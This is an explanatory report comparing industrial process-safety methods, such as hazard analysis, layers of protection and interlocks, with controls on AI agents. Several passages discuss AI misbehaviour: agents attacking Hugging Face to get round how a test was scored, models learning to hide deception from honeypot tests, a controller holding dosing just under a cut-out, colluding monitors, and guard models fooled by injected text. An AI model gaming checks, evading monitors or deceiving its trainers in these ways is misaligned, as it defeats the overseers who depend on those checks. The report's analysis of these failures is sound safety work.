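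*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adds two medical cases: an algorithm that sets insulin doses and a Dutch system that warns of sepsis in premature babies. The sepsis system is closest to the chlorine agent because it gives advice and a clinician decides. Even if an audit found the model's accuracy acceptable, a baby could still be harmed because a clinician trusted an imperfect warning too much or misread it. The researchers also noticed that a hospital can change who is in control without changing the software. If it requires doctors to use the warnings, the system starts to constrain decisions it is supposed only to inform. Requiring water works operators to justify every proposal they reject might have the same effect.

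None of those systems was an agent in this report's sense. Carlucci and colleagues came closer by studying a coding agent used inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They used a relative of STPA to look for gaps in companies' published safety arrangements and logged about 50. For example, the documents named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could cut it back. Applying STPA itself revealed a kill command that arrives too late, either because the warning sat in a queue or because the company's decision procedure was slow.

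A third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. With it, Carlucci and colleagues described four ways in which controls could weaken without any part failing:

- Staff grant more and more exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, so several safeguards loosen together.
- The company upgrades the model overnight, but its monitors are still tuned to the old one.
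- The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard against which reviewers judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check that the two match without judging the code independently.

The chlorine operator could fall into the last of these habits too. But Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company's operations and did not confirm that any of the four happens in practice. The method also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately works around its controls.

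The most encouraging result comes from ordinary software. Mylius reports that two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. If they had done the work at the start, the defects they found would probably have led to fixes that prevented at least four major incidents. This is a judgement in hindsight, and it concerns reliability rather than harm to people. Mylius also applied STPA himself to a published plan for containing an untrusted research agent, and concluded more modestly that it can find causes that unstructured discussion may miss. None of the trials on AI followed a system afterwards to see whether the predicted hazards appeared, or whether removing them prevented accidents.

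### Time, scope and the barriers at the end

Ten to twelve hours is not much for a safety-critical product, but it covered only one stage, after the workshops and interviews, and the person doing it knew the method. Such people are scarce at AI companies. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Their first impressions of STPA and FMEA came from an introduction of about five minutes to each method. Most liked the structure, but many expected company culture and a lack of expertise to get in the way. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

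AI could do some of the hazard analysis, which Mylius counts as an advantage of a systematic method. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest causes and patterns, but warn that this can skew which ones people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and found hazards in them, including unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved errors.

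Scope is a harder problem than cost. Several of the people interviewed in 2022 asked how the analysis would work for a system with no defined use or with many uses. Khlaaf would require a defined operating domain, an idea from automated driving. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets, and aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. That may be too strong, because a water works can define what it uses an agent for even if the model's developer can't foresee every use. But then each water works has to do its own analysis, probably with less expertise than the developer, and revise it when the supplier changes the model.

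Results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. Several analysts can compare their lists, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend. But a regulator would still find it easier to check that a shutdown valve closes than to check that a list of hazards is complete.

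Hazard analysis usually ends by specifying barriers. The expiry rule for chlorine proposals is an interlock, so it needs a reliable clock and flow reading, regular tests and a rule about who may bypass it. STPA helps the works decide where to put the interlock and what it should measure. Keeping it working is a separate job, which people neglected at Buncefield, where the high-level switch was in the right place but nobody had padlocked its lever.

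## The case that AI is too unlike a plant

Copying a plant's safeguards or its hazard analysis assumes that AI is enough like industrial equipment for the experience to carry over. Some who doubt this have worked in industry. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI that outperforms people at everything, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil. It is part of a series in which authors speak only for themselves. The engineer finds several ideas from the old job useful for thinking about AI, but expects the usual methods of risk assessment to mostly fail once machines are smarter than people.

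### Hidden and evident failures

Reliability engineers call a failure evident if it shows up in normal operation. Drivers soon notice a flat tyre, and refinery operators soon notice a stopped pump. A hidden failure, such as a flat spare tyre or a seized shutdown valve, goes unnoticed until someone needs the part or technicians find the fault in a proof test. In the engineer's example, a furnace malfunctions and its fuel valve won't close, so what would have been an expensive shutdown becomes a deadly fire. Evident failures can kill people too, but they give operators something to investigate and fix.

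Buncefield had both kinds of failure, in the sticking gauge and the disabled high-level switch. People noticed the gauge sticking, but nobody fixed that either, so noticing a failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will deal with it.

AI developers look for bad behaviour with honeypot tests, which put a model in a simulated situation where it might gain by deceiving its trainers. The trainers learn something important if the model fails. Someone new to the field might respond by training the model until it passes, but that training rewards both giving up deception and getting better at it. The engineer worries that this turns evident failures into hidden ones. AI researchers have nicknamed the approach "the Most Forbidden Technique", though according to the MIRI essay developers sometimes use it.

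Proof-testing a plant's shutdown valve once a year doesn't train the valve to close only during tests. Testing can leave a hidden fault behind, as it could with the Buncefield switch, but a simple pin fixed that problem. A model that had learned to recognise tests would be much harder to fix, because the tests would no longer show whether the fix had worked.

The engineer bases all this on how training works and reports no experiment. The argument makes a good case for keeping some tests out of training, but it doesn't show how often training on tests hides bad behaviour instead of removing it.

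### A refinery's risk and a survey's

Engineers often sort risks on a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side and consequences along the other. They usually round probabilities to the nearest factor of ten and state them for a fixed period, typically a year. A risk that ranks highest on both might justify shutting down the whole plant.

The engineer very roughly estimates that a well-run American oil company routinely accepts, from any single source, at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. An average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash is about the same. People knowingly accept more risk in crewed spaceflight, where NASA's limit is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. For accidents that could kill hundreds or thousands, companies do longer assessments and add more layers of protection.

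To place AI on the matrix, the engineer needs a worst credible scenario, which the essay assumes is human extinction, and a probability for it. A refinery has years or decades of failure records and detailed models of how accidents happen. AI companies have benchmarks, but nobody has a record of what happens after people build a machine smarter than themselves. The engineer therefore borrows the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. That is 500 to 1,000 times the refinery figure, and it concerns the death of everyone instead of one person.

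The engineer warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The survey figure covers a whole field, while the refinery figure covers one source of risk. The survey figure is also a total, not an annual risk, and it leaves out the benefits of AI and the effects on future generations. Even so, the engineer argues that dividing it by ten several times would still leave an extraordinary risk.

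The survey's total risk can't be converted to an annual risk, because at least one version of the question had no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces that version, to which 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so some of them may have been imagining a future in which people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a probability of avoiding extinction means little without its time period and assumptions.

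Some newer estimates give a time period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The last column below spreads each figure evenly over its period, which is crude but makes the figures comparable.

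| Risk | Source | Stated probability | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death from a single source at a refinery | MIRI | 1 in 10,000 | One year | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | Forecasting Research Institute | 2% | By 2100 | About 1 in 3,700 |
| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | Forecasting Research Institute | 10% | By 2100 | About 1 in 700 |
| Human extinction from AI, Hubinger's estimate | Los Angeles Times | Over 10% | Ten years | Over 1 in 100 |
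| Extinction or severe disempowerment, 2023 survey | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 5% | None given | Unknown |

Allowing for time narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. Even the lowest of the AI figures that come with a date is higher than the refinery's, and it concerns hundreds of millions of deaths.

A bigger weakness is that the AI figures are opinions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that expert surveys suffer from selection effects and depend heavily on wording. In one survey, researchers gave median arrival dates more than 69 years apart for two similar descriptions of human-level AI. A later survey by AI Impacts, which also ran the first, found a median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, but only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, according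 to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Khlaaf, the safety engineer who objected to giving machine learning plant-style reliability ratings, goes further in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She argues that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof, and she thinks predictions of extinction are not. If she is right, the survey figure doesn't belong on a risk matrix. But the lack of data doesn't show that the risk is small, and a plant manager with no failure data for a reactor would not normally take that as permission to start it.

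Plant engineers also estimate residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. If the risk starts at 5 to 10%, the two together would reduce it to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly decided he would quit if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. His colleagues could calculate that chance from known physics, but nobody can do the same for AI.

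As far as the engineer knows, no major AI company has published an estimate of the residual risk from its work. The companies could publish one without accepting the survey figure or the case for a ban, but with so little failure data, it would still depend largely on judgement.

### Known systems and defined limits

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, discusses the lack of understanding behind the missing data. The post responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called it a very dumb mistake for AI safety researchers to reject other professions' safety practices. Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built equipment that had to work the first time, including a sensor package for a probe that flew into the sun's corona. He didn't do that work himself and says he is not really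 an expert.

Byrnes's colleagues began by writing down exactly what a device had to do and under what conditions. They then built models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. They compared these predictions with detailed measurements, rather than just checking that the device passed, because they wanted to find anything the models had left out.

Byrnes thinks this fails at the first step for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Engineers can specify that a sensor must report a reading every so many milliseconds, within a certain error. They couldn't write a similar specification for an AI meant to found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. An AI that could invent one would be valuable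 because it could do work that nobody knew how to specify.

In his view, specifying only what the AI must not do doesn't solve the problem. A capable system would find loopholes in the letter of a long list of prohibitions. If it could reliably follow their spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work just as well, but nobody knows how to build a system that reliably follows that rule either.

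Byrnes still calls industrial practice the bare minimum for a system that has to work first time in new conditions, and criticises AI companies for racing ahead without it. He and Achiam want much of the same engineering, but Byrnes doesn't think anyone yet knows how to do it for AGI.

Readers of the post raised some good objections. One noted that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, and another thought they worked fairly well. A third wanted engineers to aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as 99.99% success at resisting certain attacks. Byrnes is willing to believe that a language model could be that reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but he worries about what happens when the situation changes. A car that almost never fails on a warm, dry indoor track may still fail at high speed in cold rain.

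The agent that proposes chlorine setpoints is closer to the indoor track. It has one kind of output, and the waterworks can specify which setpoints are acceptable at which flows. Byrnes's argument applies much more strongly to an agent with a command line, an internet connection and a month to pursue a loosely worded goal.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a similar boundary using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system with feedback. They use "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for governance and for finding and correcting failures afterwards. Under these definitions, an interlock is control, while reviewing an alarm history is oversight. Someone who spots a problem in time still needs a control to act on it.

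In their account, a system can be controlled without constant human judgement only if it is known, has defined limits on what it may do, and gives enough feedback to show what it is doing. A fuel-injection pump meets all three conditions. It runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers can describe in advance every situation it has to handle.

General-purpose AI often falls short on all three:

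- The system is poorly understood. A language model may change a large program in ways whose effects even the program's developers can't predict.
- Its limits shift with its use. A driverless car that pulls over and waits for instructions may be acceptable while an adult is on board, but nobody may notice the problem if the car carries only parcels or children.
- Feedback may miss the failure. Keeping a log of an agent's actions helps only if the person or program checking it can recognise a mistake.

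Manheim and Homewood base their argument on a review of earlier research and don't test any particular AI system. They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems but doubt that either control or oversight will be enough for many of the more autonomous systems that companies may build. They don't think putting a person in the loop ensures effective oversight, because people get tired, lose skills and may not react in time.

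An interlock requires a known system, but engineers don't have to understand every part of it. They can design the high-flow cut-out without knowing anything about the controller that drives the pump, because all the chlorine has to pass through one pipe. They need to understand the pipe, the pump and the dose. For a general-purpose agent, they would need to know every route by which it could cause harm, and few people who deploy an agent with broad access could list those routes.

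### When the controller works against its safeguards

A corroded valve is no more likely to jam when the high-level switch is out for repair than when it is working. Plant reliability figures depend on this independence. A safeguard that fails one time in ten stops nine dangerous events out of ten only if those events occur regardless of whether it is working. An opponent who can find out when the safeguard is broken will act then, which makes the one-in-ten figure a poor guide to the risk. Sceptics fear that a capable AI could be such an opponent.

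The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face gives some support to the view that AI is too unlike a plant. SMARTmania reports that an investigation by outside organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get around it. Plant equipment, such as a valve, can't try to get around its proof test. Still, the episode doesn't show agents disabling a safeguard in order to hurt people.

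A controller can weaken a plant's protection without aiming to. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, a post in a newsletter for process-safety professionals, describes an imaginary AI controller on a crude oil unit. Its designers reward it for throughput and forbid it to exceed the equipment's limits. The controller learns that running very close to those limits raises production by 1 or 2%. It breaks no rule, but a sticky valve or a brief instrument error could now push the unit out of control. The post adds that many control systems already tend to operate this way, though without full autonomy.

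One reply to the sceptics is that plants already face deliberate attacks. In 2017 hackers installed malware known as Triton on the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that one of them was Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. It reports no court ruling on the charges. According to the indictment, the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal, which an engineer would call a hidden failure.

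The attempt went wrong when the malware caused a fault and the safety system automatically shut the plant down, twice. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Financial Sanctions Update* (2022), which includes Britain's reasons for sanctioning the institute, mentions evidence that the shutdown was inadvertent and says it lasted over a week. The attempt could also have caused an explosion and a release of toxic gas, according to the UK government's *UK exposes Russian spy agency behind cyber incidents*.

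Triton shows that process safety can't assume corrosion and chance failures are the only threats. It is also a slightly awkward example for anyone defending the comparison, because the plant was protected partly by the attackers' mistake. The plant did shut down, as a fail-safe design should when something breaks, but a more competent attack might have left no sign until the safety system was needed.

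Another reply is that people defeat safeguards too, which is one reason plants control bypasses. People can also adapt to a safeguard without setting out to defeat it, as the Buncefield supervisors did when they used the alarms to decide when to stop filling their tanks. If operators count as controllers, then process safety has long experience with controllers that adapt to their safeguards.

These replies answer only part of the objection. A plant can try to keep hackers away from its safety system, but an agent that runs the process needs access to readings and commands. Supervisors adapt slowly and know they could die in an explosion, lose their jobs or go to prison. An AI controller may meet the same safeguard thousands of times in training. If its score depends on production, training will reinforce any behavior that keeps production high without triggering the safeguard, whether or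 not anyone intended it.

One of Byrnes's readers suggests that if a data centre runs many copies of an AI and one in a thousand misbehaves, the others might catch it, much as institutions cope with a few dishonest employees. That works only if the copies don't share the same fault.

Suppose a learning controller runs the chlorine pump and gets a higher score for killing more germs, with too little penalty for excess chlorine. If the cut-out trips at a fixed flow of chlorine solution, the controller could learn to hold the flow just under that limit all night, when little water is moving through the main, and overdose the water without tripping the cut-out. Engineers could fix this by tying the limit to the water flow so that the cut-out allows only safe doses, because they know what a safe dose of chlorine is. Nobody has yet defined an equivalent limit for an agent with a command line and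 an open-ended task.

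## Interlocks: can a barrier be independent of the AI it limits?

The cut-out on the chlorine pump doesn't use the analyser's readings or the controller's signals, so it keeps working if either is faulty. Plant engineers can calculate how much this separation reduces risk. The same calculation helps to sort the limits people place on AI systems, because some of those limits share a lot with the model they are meant to limit.

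### What a shared sensor costs

In layer of protection analysis, engineers multiply the yearly frequency of a starting fault by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand to get the number of accidents a year. A protection layer is a safeguard that can prevent the accident even if the others fail. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) gives the formula with typical values, including 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm, which matches HSE's figure.

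Suppose the example tank's inlet valve jams open once in ten years on average. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows per year

That is one overflow in 10,000 years. Now let the alarm and the safety system share a level sensor that is stuck 1% of the time, and let the other two probabilities cover everything except the sensor. While the sensor is stuck, neither layer can work, and a jammed valve is enough to cause an overflow:

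- sensor stuck: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year
- sensor working: 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000099 per year

The total is about 0.0011 overflows per year, or one in 900 years. The sensor makes an overflow eleven times as likely, even though it works 99% of the time.

Making the rest of the safety system, including the shutdown valve, ten times as dependable would lower the total by only 8%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the sensor. Adding a second sensor that is just as unreliable but fails independently of the first would lower it further, to about 0.0002 per year.

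### Proof tests and integrity levels

The safety system's 0.01 depends on how often technicians test it. For a fault that stays hidden until a test, engineers use a simple approximation:

probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The probability that the valve has seized climbs steadily from near zero after one test until the next, so its average is half its final value. If a valve seizes once in 50 years on average (a rate of 0.02 per year) and technicians test it every year, the average probability is 0.01. If they test it every three years, the average is 0.03, and the tank overflows three times as often. This approximation holds only while the probability is small and the test finds every fault. If the yearly test misses 30% of faults, and only an overhaul every ten years finds those, the average probability rises to 0.037.

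IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. For a safeguard that acts only occasionally, they are:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
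| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The example safety system is on the boundary between levels 1 and 2. An operator who misses one alarm in ten doesn't quite reach level 1.

The proof-test formula doesn't work for a guard model, because software faults don't build up between tests. A guard model that misclassifies a certain kind of text does so from the day it is installed, and will pass every test that leaves such text out, so testing twice as often with the same questions doesn't halve the risk. Even a very good test score is weak evidence of a low probability of failure on demand unless the test resembles the demands in real use.

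### Fixed limits and guard models

The file permissions, spending cap and missing network connection in Boxwrench's guide don't depend on any model's judgement. An operating system blocks access to a forbidden folder, whatever reason the agent gives. These limits stay the same even if prompt injection changes what the agent tries to do.

Fixed limits can still fail. An administrator may grant too many permissions, leave a password where the agent can find it, or overlook a tool that can open its own network connection. After the attack on Hugging Face, the UN panel listed network isolation and credential handling among the failures, so fixed limits had failed to stop the agents. A capable agent may also find a software flaw that nobody knew about. But an administrator can at least test a blocked connection by trying to use it, much as a technician tests a valve.

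A guard model is more flexible because it can catch a harmful request that no rule covers. It is also much more similar to the model it screens. The two may share training data and methods, and one developer may have built both from the same base model. They often read the same text, so a malicious web page that misleads the screened model can also reach the guard.

Suppose a guard model misses one in ten harmful actions during testing, and that in real use one in ten of the agent's harmful actions comes from text that misleads both models. The guard misses all of those and a tenth of the others, or 19% in total. If half of the harmful actions come from such text, it misses 55%. These figures are invented, but they show why a guard can miss far more in use than in testing. Attackers also look for text that misleads both models, so the share of harmful actions that come from it will probably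 rise above the level measured in testing.

### Training methods that could fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* takes the question of shared failure to the training methods themselves. It compares seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers don't use it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in a sudden jump.
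- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- AI systems that are supposed to check each other collude.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in many other areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- The model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

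| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that could defeat it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another model rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
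| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not act | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The three techniques at the top of the table are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. They also share five of the seven conditions that could defeat a technique, so a developer who uses all three has far fewer than three independent layers. Every technique except Scientist AI is vulnerable to a model carrying the wrong lesson into new situations. Debate and representation engineering share only that vulnerability. Debate has four others and representation engineering has one, and each technique holds up against the other's.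 The two might therefore work well together, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

The counts are rough estimates based on reasoning and a review of earlier research, without measurements, and the paper calls its analysis "highly exploratory". The paper warns in its text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but its table lists the technique as free of both. Counting them would raise the 2 to a 4. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing at the same time, so the counts cannot serve as inputs to the layer formula.

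The comparison deliberately leaves out monitoring and other controls around a model, which the paper describes as promising additions because they work so differently. This gives some indirect support to fixed limits. A file permission doesn't depend on how the model generalised from its training, although it still depends on people tolerating the inconvenience.

### The same command in two plant states

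A guard model can also fail because it lacks the necessary information. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) studies this problem using typed commands to industrial controllers. It cites an existing interface in which people change the settings of a spray-coating machine by typing to a language model, and nothing checks the model's commands before they reach the controller.

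The main example is the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine has a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone reaching into it. The command is safe if the curtain is clear but dangerous if someone has broken the beams. The wording is the same in both cases, so a model given only the command can't tell them apart.

The researchers proved that this limit applies to any model, however capable. Suppose a model that sees only the command allows it with probability *q*. It is right with probability *q* when the command is safe and with probability 1 − *q* when it is dangerous. On average it gets *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 of the two cases right, whatever the value of *q*, so always allowing, always refusing and tossing a coin are equally accurate.

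To test this, the researchers built 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair put the same command in two machine states that called for opposite answers, and a model scored only if it got both right. Four fairly small, publicly available models judged each case five times, and each model's most frequent answer counted. The researchers first gave the models only the command, then added the safety rules, and finally added the machine's current readings.

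| Model | Pairs correct, command only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The few successes without machine state were luck, since the models had given different answers to identical questions. This problem would not be visible from accuracy alone. Over a wider set of 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe, Mistral Small was given only the text, refused every command and scored 66%. Mistral 7B allowed every command and scored 34%. Neither model could tell a safe case from an unsafe one, though the scores make Mistral Small look far safer.

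When the researchers swapped the readings within each pair, the better models mostly reversed their answers, so they were responding to the values. Llama 3.1 still refused nearly everything, even with full information. An ordinary program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right. This suggests that engineers don't need a language model to apply a rule they can write down. The program's score doesn't show that the rules would keep a real machine safe, because the same rules defined the correct answers.

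The researchers also tried two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3, which were given only the text of the commands. Llama Guard flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that were harmless in normal operation, so its warnings did not reflect the machine's state. Both models did better on the 87 commands whose wording asked to bypass a safeguard. Llama Guard missed 34 of these and Granite missed 2.

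Taukoor and colleagues conclude that a guard model can screen requests early on but can't replace a final check against the rules and the machine's current state. That check needs readings from a trusted source. If the agent reports that the light curtain is clear, the check depends on the agent it is supposed to limit, much as the two layers depended on one level sensor. The state must also stay the same between the check and the action. It had changed by the time the water works operator approved a chlorine proposal two and a half hours late. The researchers would keep the controller's own interlocks as well.

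The test was small, the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves, and no command reached a real or simulated machine. The readings were also complete and correct, which real readings often aren't. Larger models would probably score better than these four when given the machine's state, but without it they face the same limit. The limit also applies outside factories. A guard that reads only the command "Delete last year's reports" can't determine whether the office has another copy, so it can't distinguish a harmless deletion from a disastrous one.

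Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion about agents in general. In their example, a carer asks a service robot to visit three rooms. Checking the plan can confirm that it follows the rules, but only current information shows that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and only monitoring on the way shows whether the robot is moving too fast. They therefore want separate checks before the agent looks at the world, before it acts and while it acts.

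Each of those three checks covers a different danger, so all three have to work, and their failure probabilities don't multiply as those of a plant's redundant protection layers do. If each check fails 1% of the time, the whole arrangement could fail up to 3% of the time. Three redundant layers with the same failure rate, failing independently, would all fail together once in a million demands. A developer who advertises three layers of protection could mean either arrangement. Bensalem and colleagues present their design as an argument and list estimating its probabilities among the unsolved problems.

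### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread the beam out. For X-rays, the machine fired a high-intensity electron beam at a foil that turned it into X-rays. The high-intensity beam should never reach a patient without the foil in place. A hardware interlock can enforce a condition like this with a switch that cuts power to the high-intensity beam when the foil is out of place.

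Software mainly made the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 more convenient to operate, but it controlled everything on the Therac-25. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the designers removed many of the hardware interlocks and had the software do the safety checks instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive radiation overdoses, killing some patients and seriously injuring others.

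Two layers in the formula, the basic control system and the safety system, had become the same program. A fault in that program could cause an overdose and disable the check that should have stopped it. The manufacturer's first safety analysis didn't reveal this because, as *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes, it left out the software. When patients began to be harmed, the investigators assumed the hardware was at fault and looked only there.

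Leveson and Turner consider it unusual that coding errors contributed to the overdoses. They write that most accidents involving computers come from mistakes in the requirements, such as leaving out a situation nobody thought of. A learned model is even more exposed to this problem, because nobody writes out its requirements in full. The protection from a switch on the foil doesn't depend on which kind of mistake the software has made.

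The Therac-25 shows what can happen when designers trust a controller enough to remove the barriers around it, though it ran conventional software and so isn't direct evidence about AI. Designers are still tempted to do this. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those backups.

### Thirty-five days at a chemical plant

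The Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR kept the barriers in place when they had an AI system control part of a JSR chemical plant. The system ran for 840 hours without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) called this a world first, based on its own survey.

The system ran a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The two substances here boiled at similar temperatures. The valves had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional automation had not worked under these conditions, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand.

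The AI used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. It trained on a simulator that the companies had built from the plant's design data. The companies then compared its decisions with past operating records, including records of times when problems occurred. Next they ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. The AI moved valves only after these checks. The plant's existing interlocks stayed in place, the control system still worked with the emergency shutdown equipment, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

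Yokogawa reports that the product met its standards and that people had to do little more than watch. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the AI after it had controlled the column for almost a year. Both accounts come from companies with an interest in the result, and neither company published how often the interlocks acted.

The trial shows that a learned controller can run a difficult unit, but it provides much less evidence about whether the barriers would stop a bad decision. If a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, the chance of one in any 35 days is about 1%, so the safety system was probably never needed during the trial. Even over a full year, the chance would be only about 10%.

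A learned controller could also cause dangerous faults more often, as the imaginary one on the crude oil unit might by running close to the limits. If faults started ten times as often, the plant would have ten times as many accidents, even with perfectly independent layers. Independence keeps the layers' estimated failure probabilities accurate, but how often faults start still depends on the controller.

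### What the standards allow

The JSR arrangement, with AI in the control system and conventional equipment in the safety system, is roughly what the standards favour. In *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, Sovrano and Masetti (2022) say that IEC 61508 advises against using AI in safety software at integrity level 2 or above. The objection is that AI makes it harder to show that software meets its specification, has no design faults, behaves predictably and can be tested properly. They read the process industry's standard as equally strict. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, but they think it has kept AI out of safety functions in practice.

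Sovrano and Masetti wanted the rules loosened because they thought AI could make power, water and transport systems more efficient. Some of their examples, such as predicting nuisance alarms or checking the condition of equipment, don't need an AI to make the final safety decision. A plant could get much of the benefit while a relay still controls the shutdown valve.

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes methods and risks for three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The JSR column is an example of the second. A guard model that alone decides whether to block a dangerous action is an example of the first, which IEC 61508 discourages most.

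In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, partly because they can invent plausible but false information.

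The agencies do accept AI in other parts of a plant. They want any process that uses it to have conventional automation or manual control as a fallback, with thresholds set in advance for when to switch. They also prefer plants to send data out to an AI system rather than give it a standing connection into the control network. Boxwrench similarly refuses to give agents even read-only access to live equipment.

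However, CISA also suggests that as a plant gains experience, its software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values towards anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. This might catch subtle faults that a fixed limit would miss. But the program's judgement is much harder for a technician to test than a fixed limit, so anomaly detection makes more sense as an addition to the fixed limit than as a replacement.

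### A measurable sign of danger

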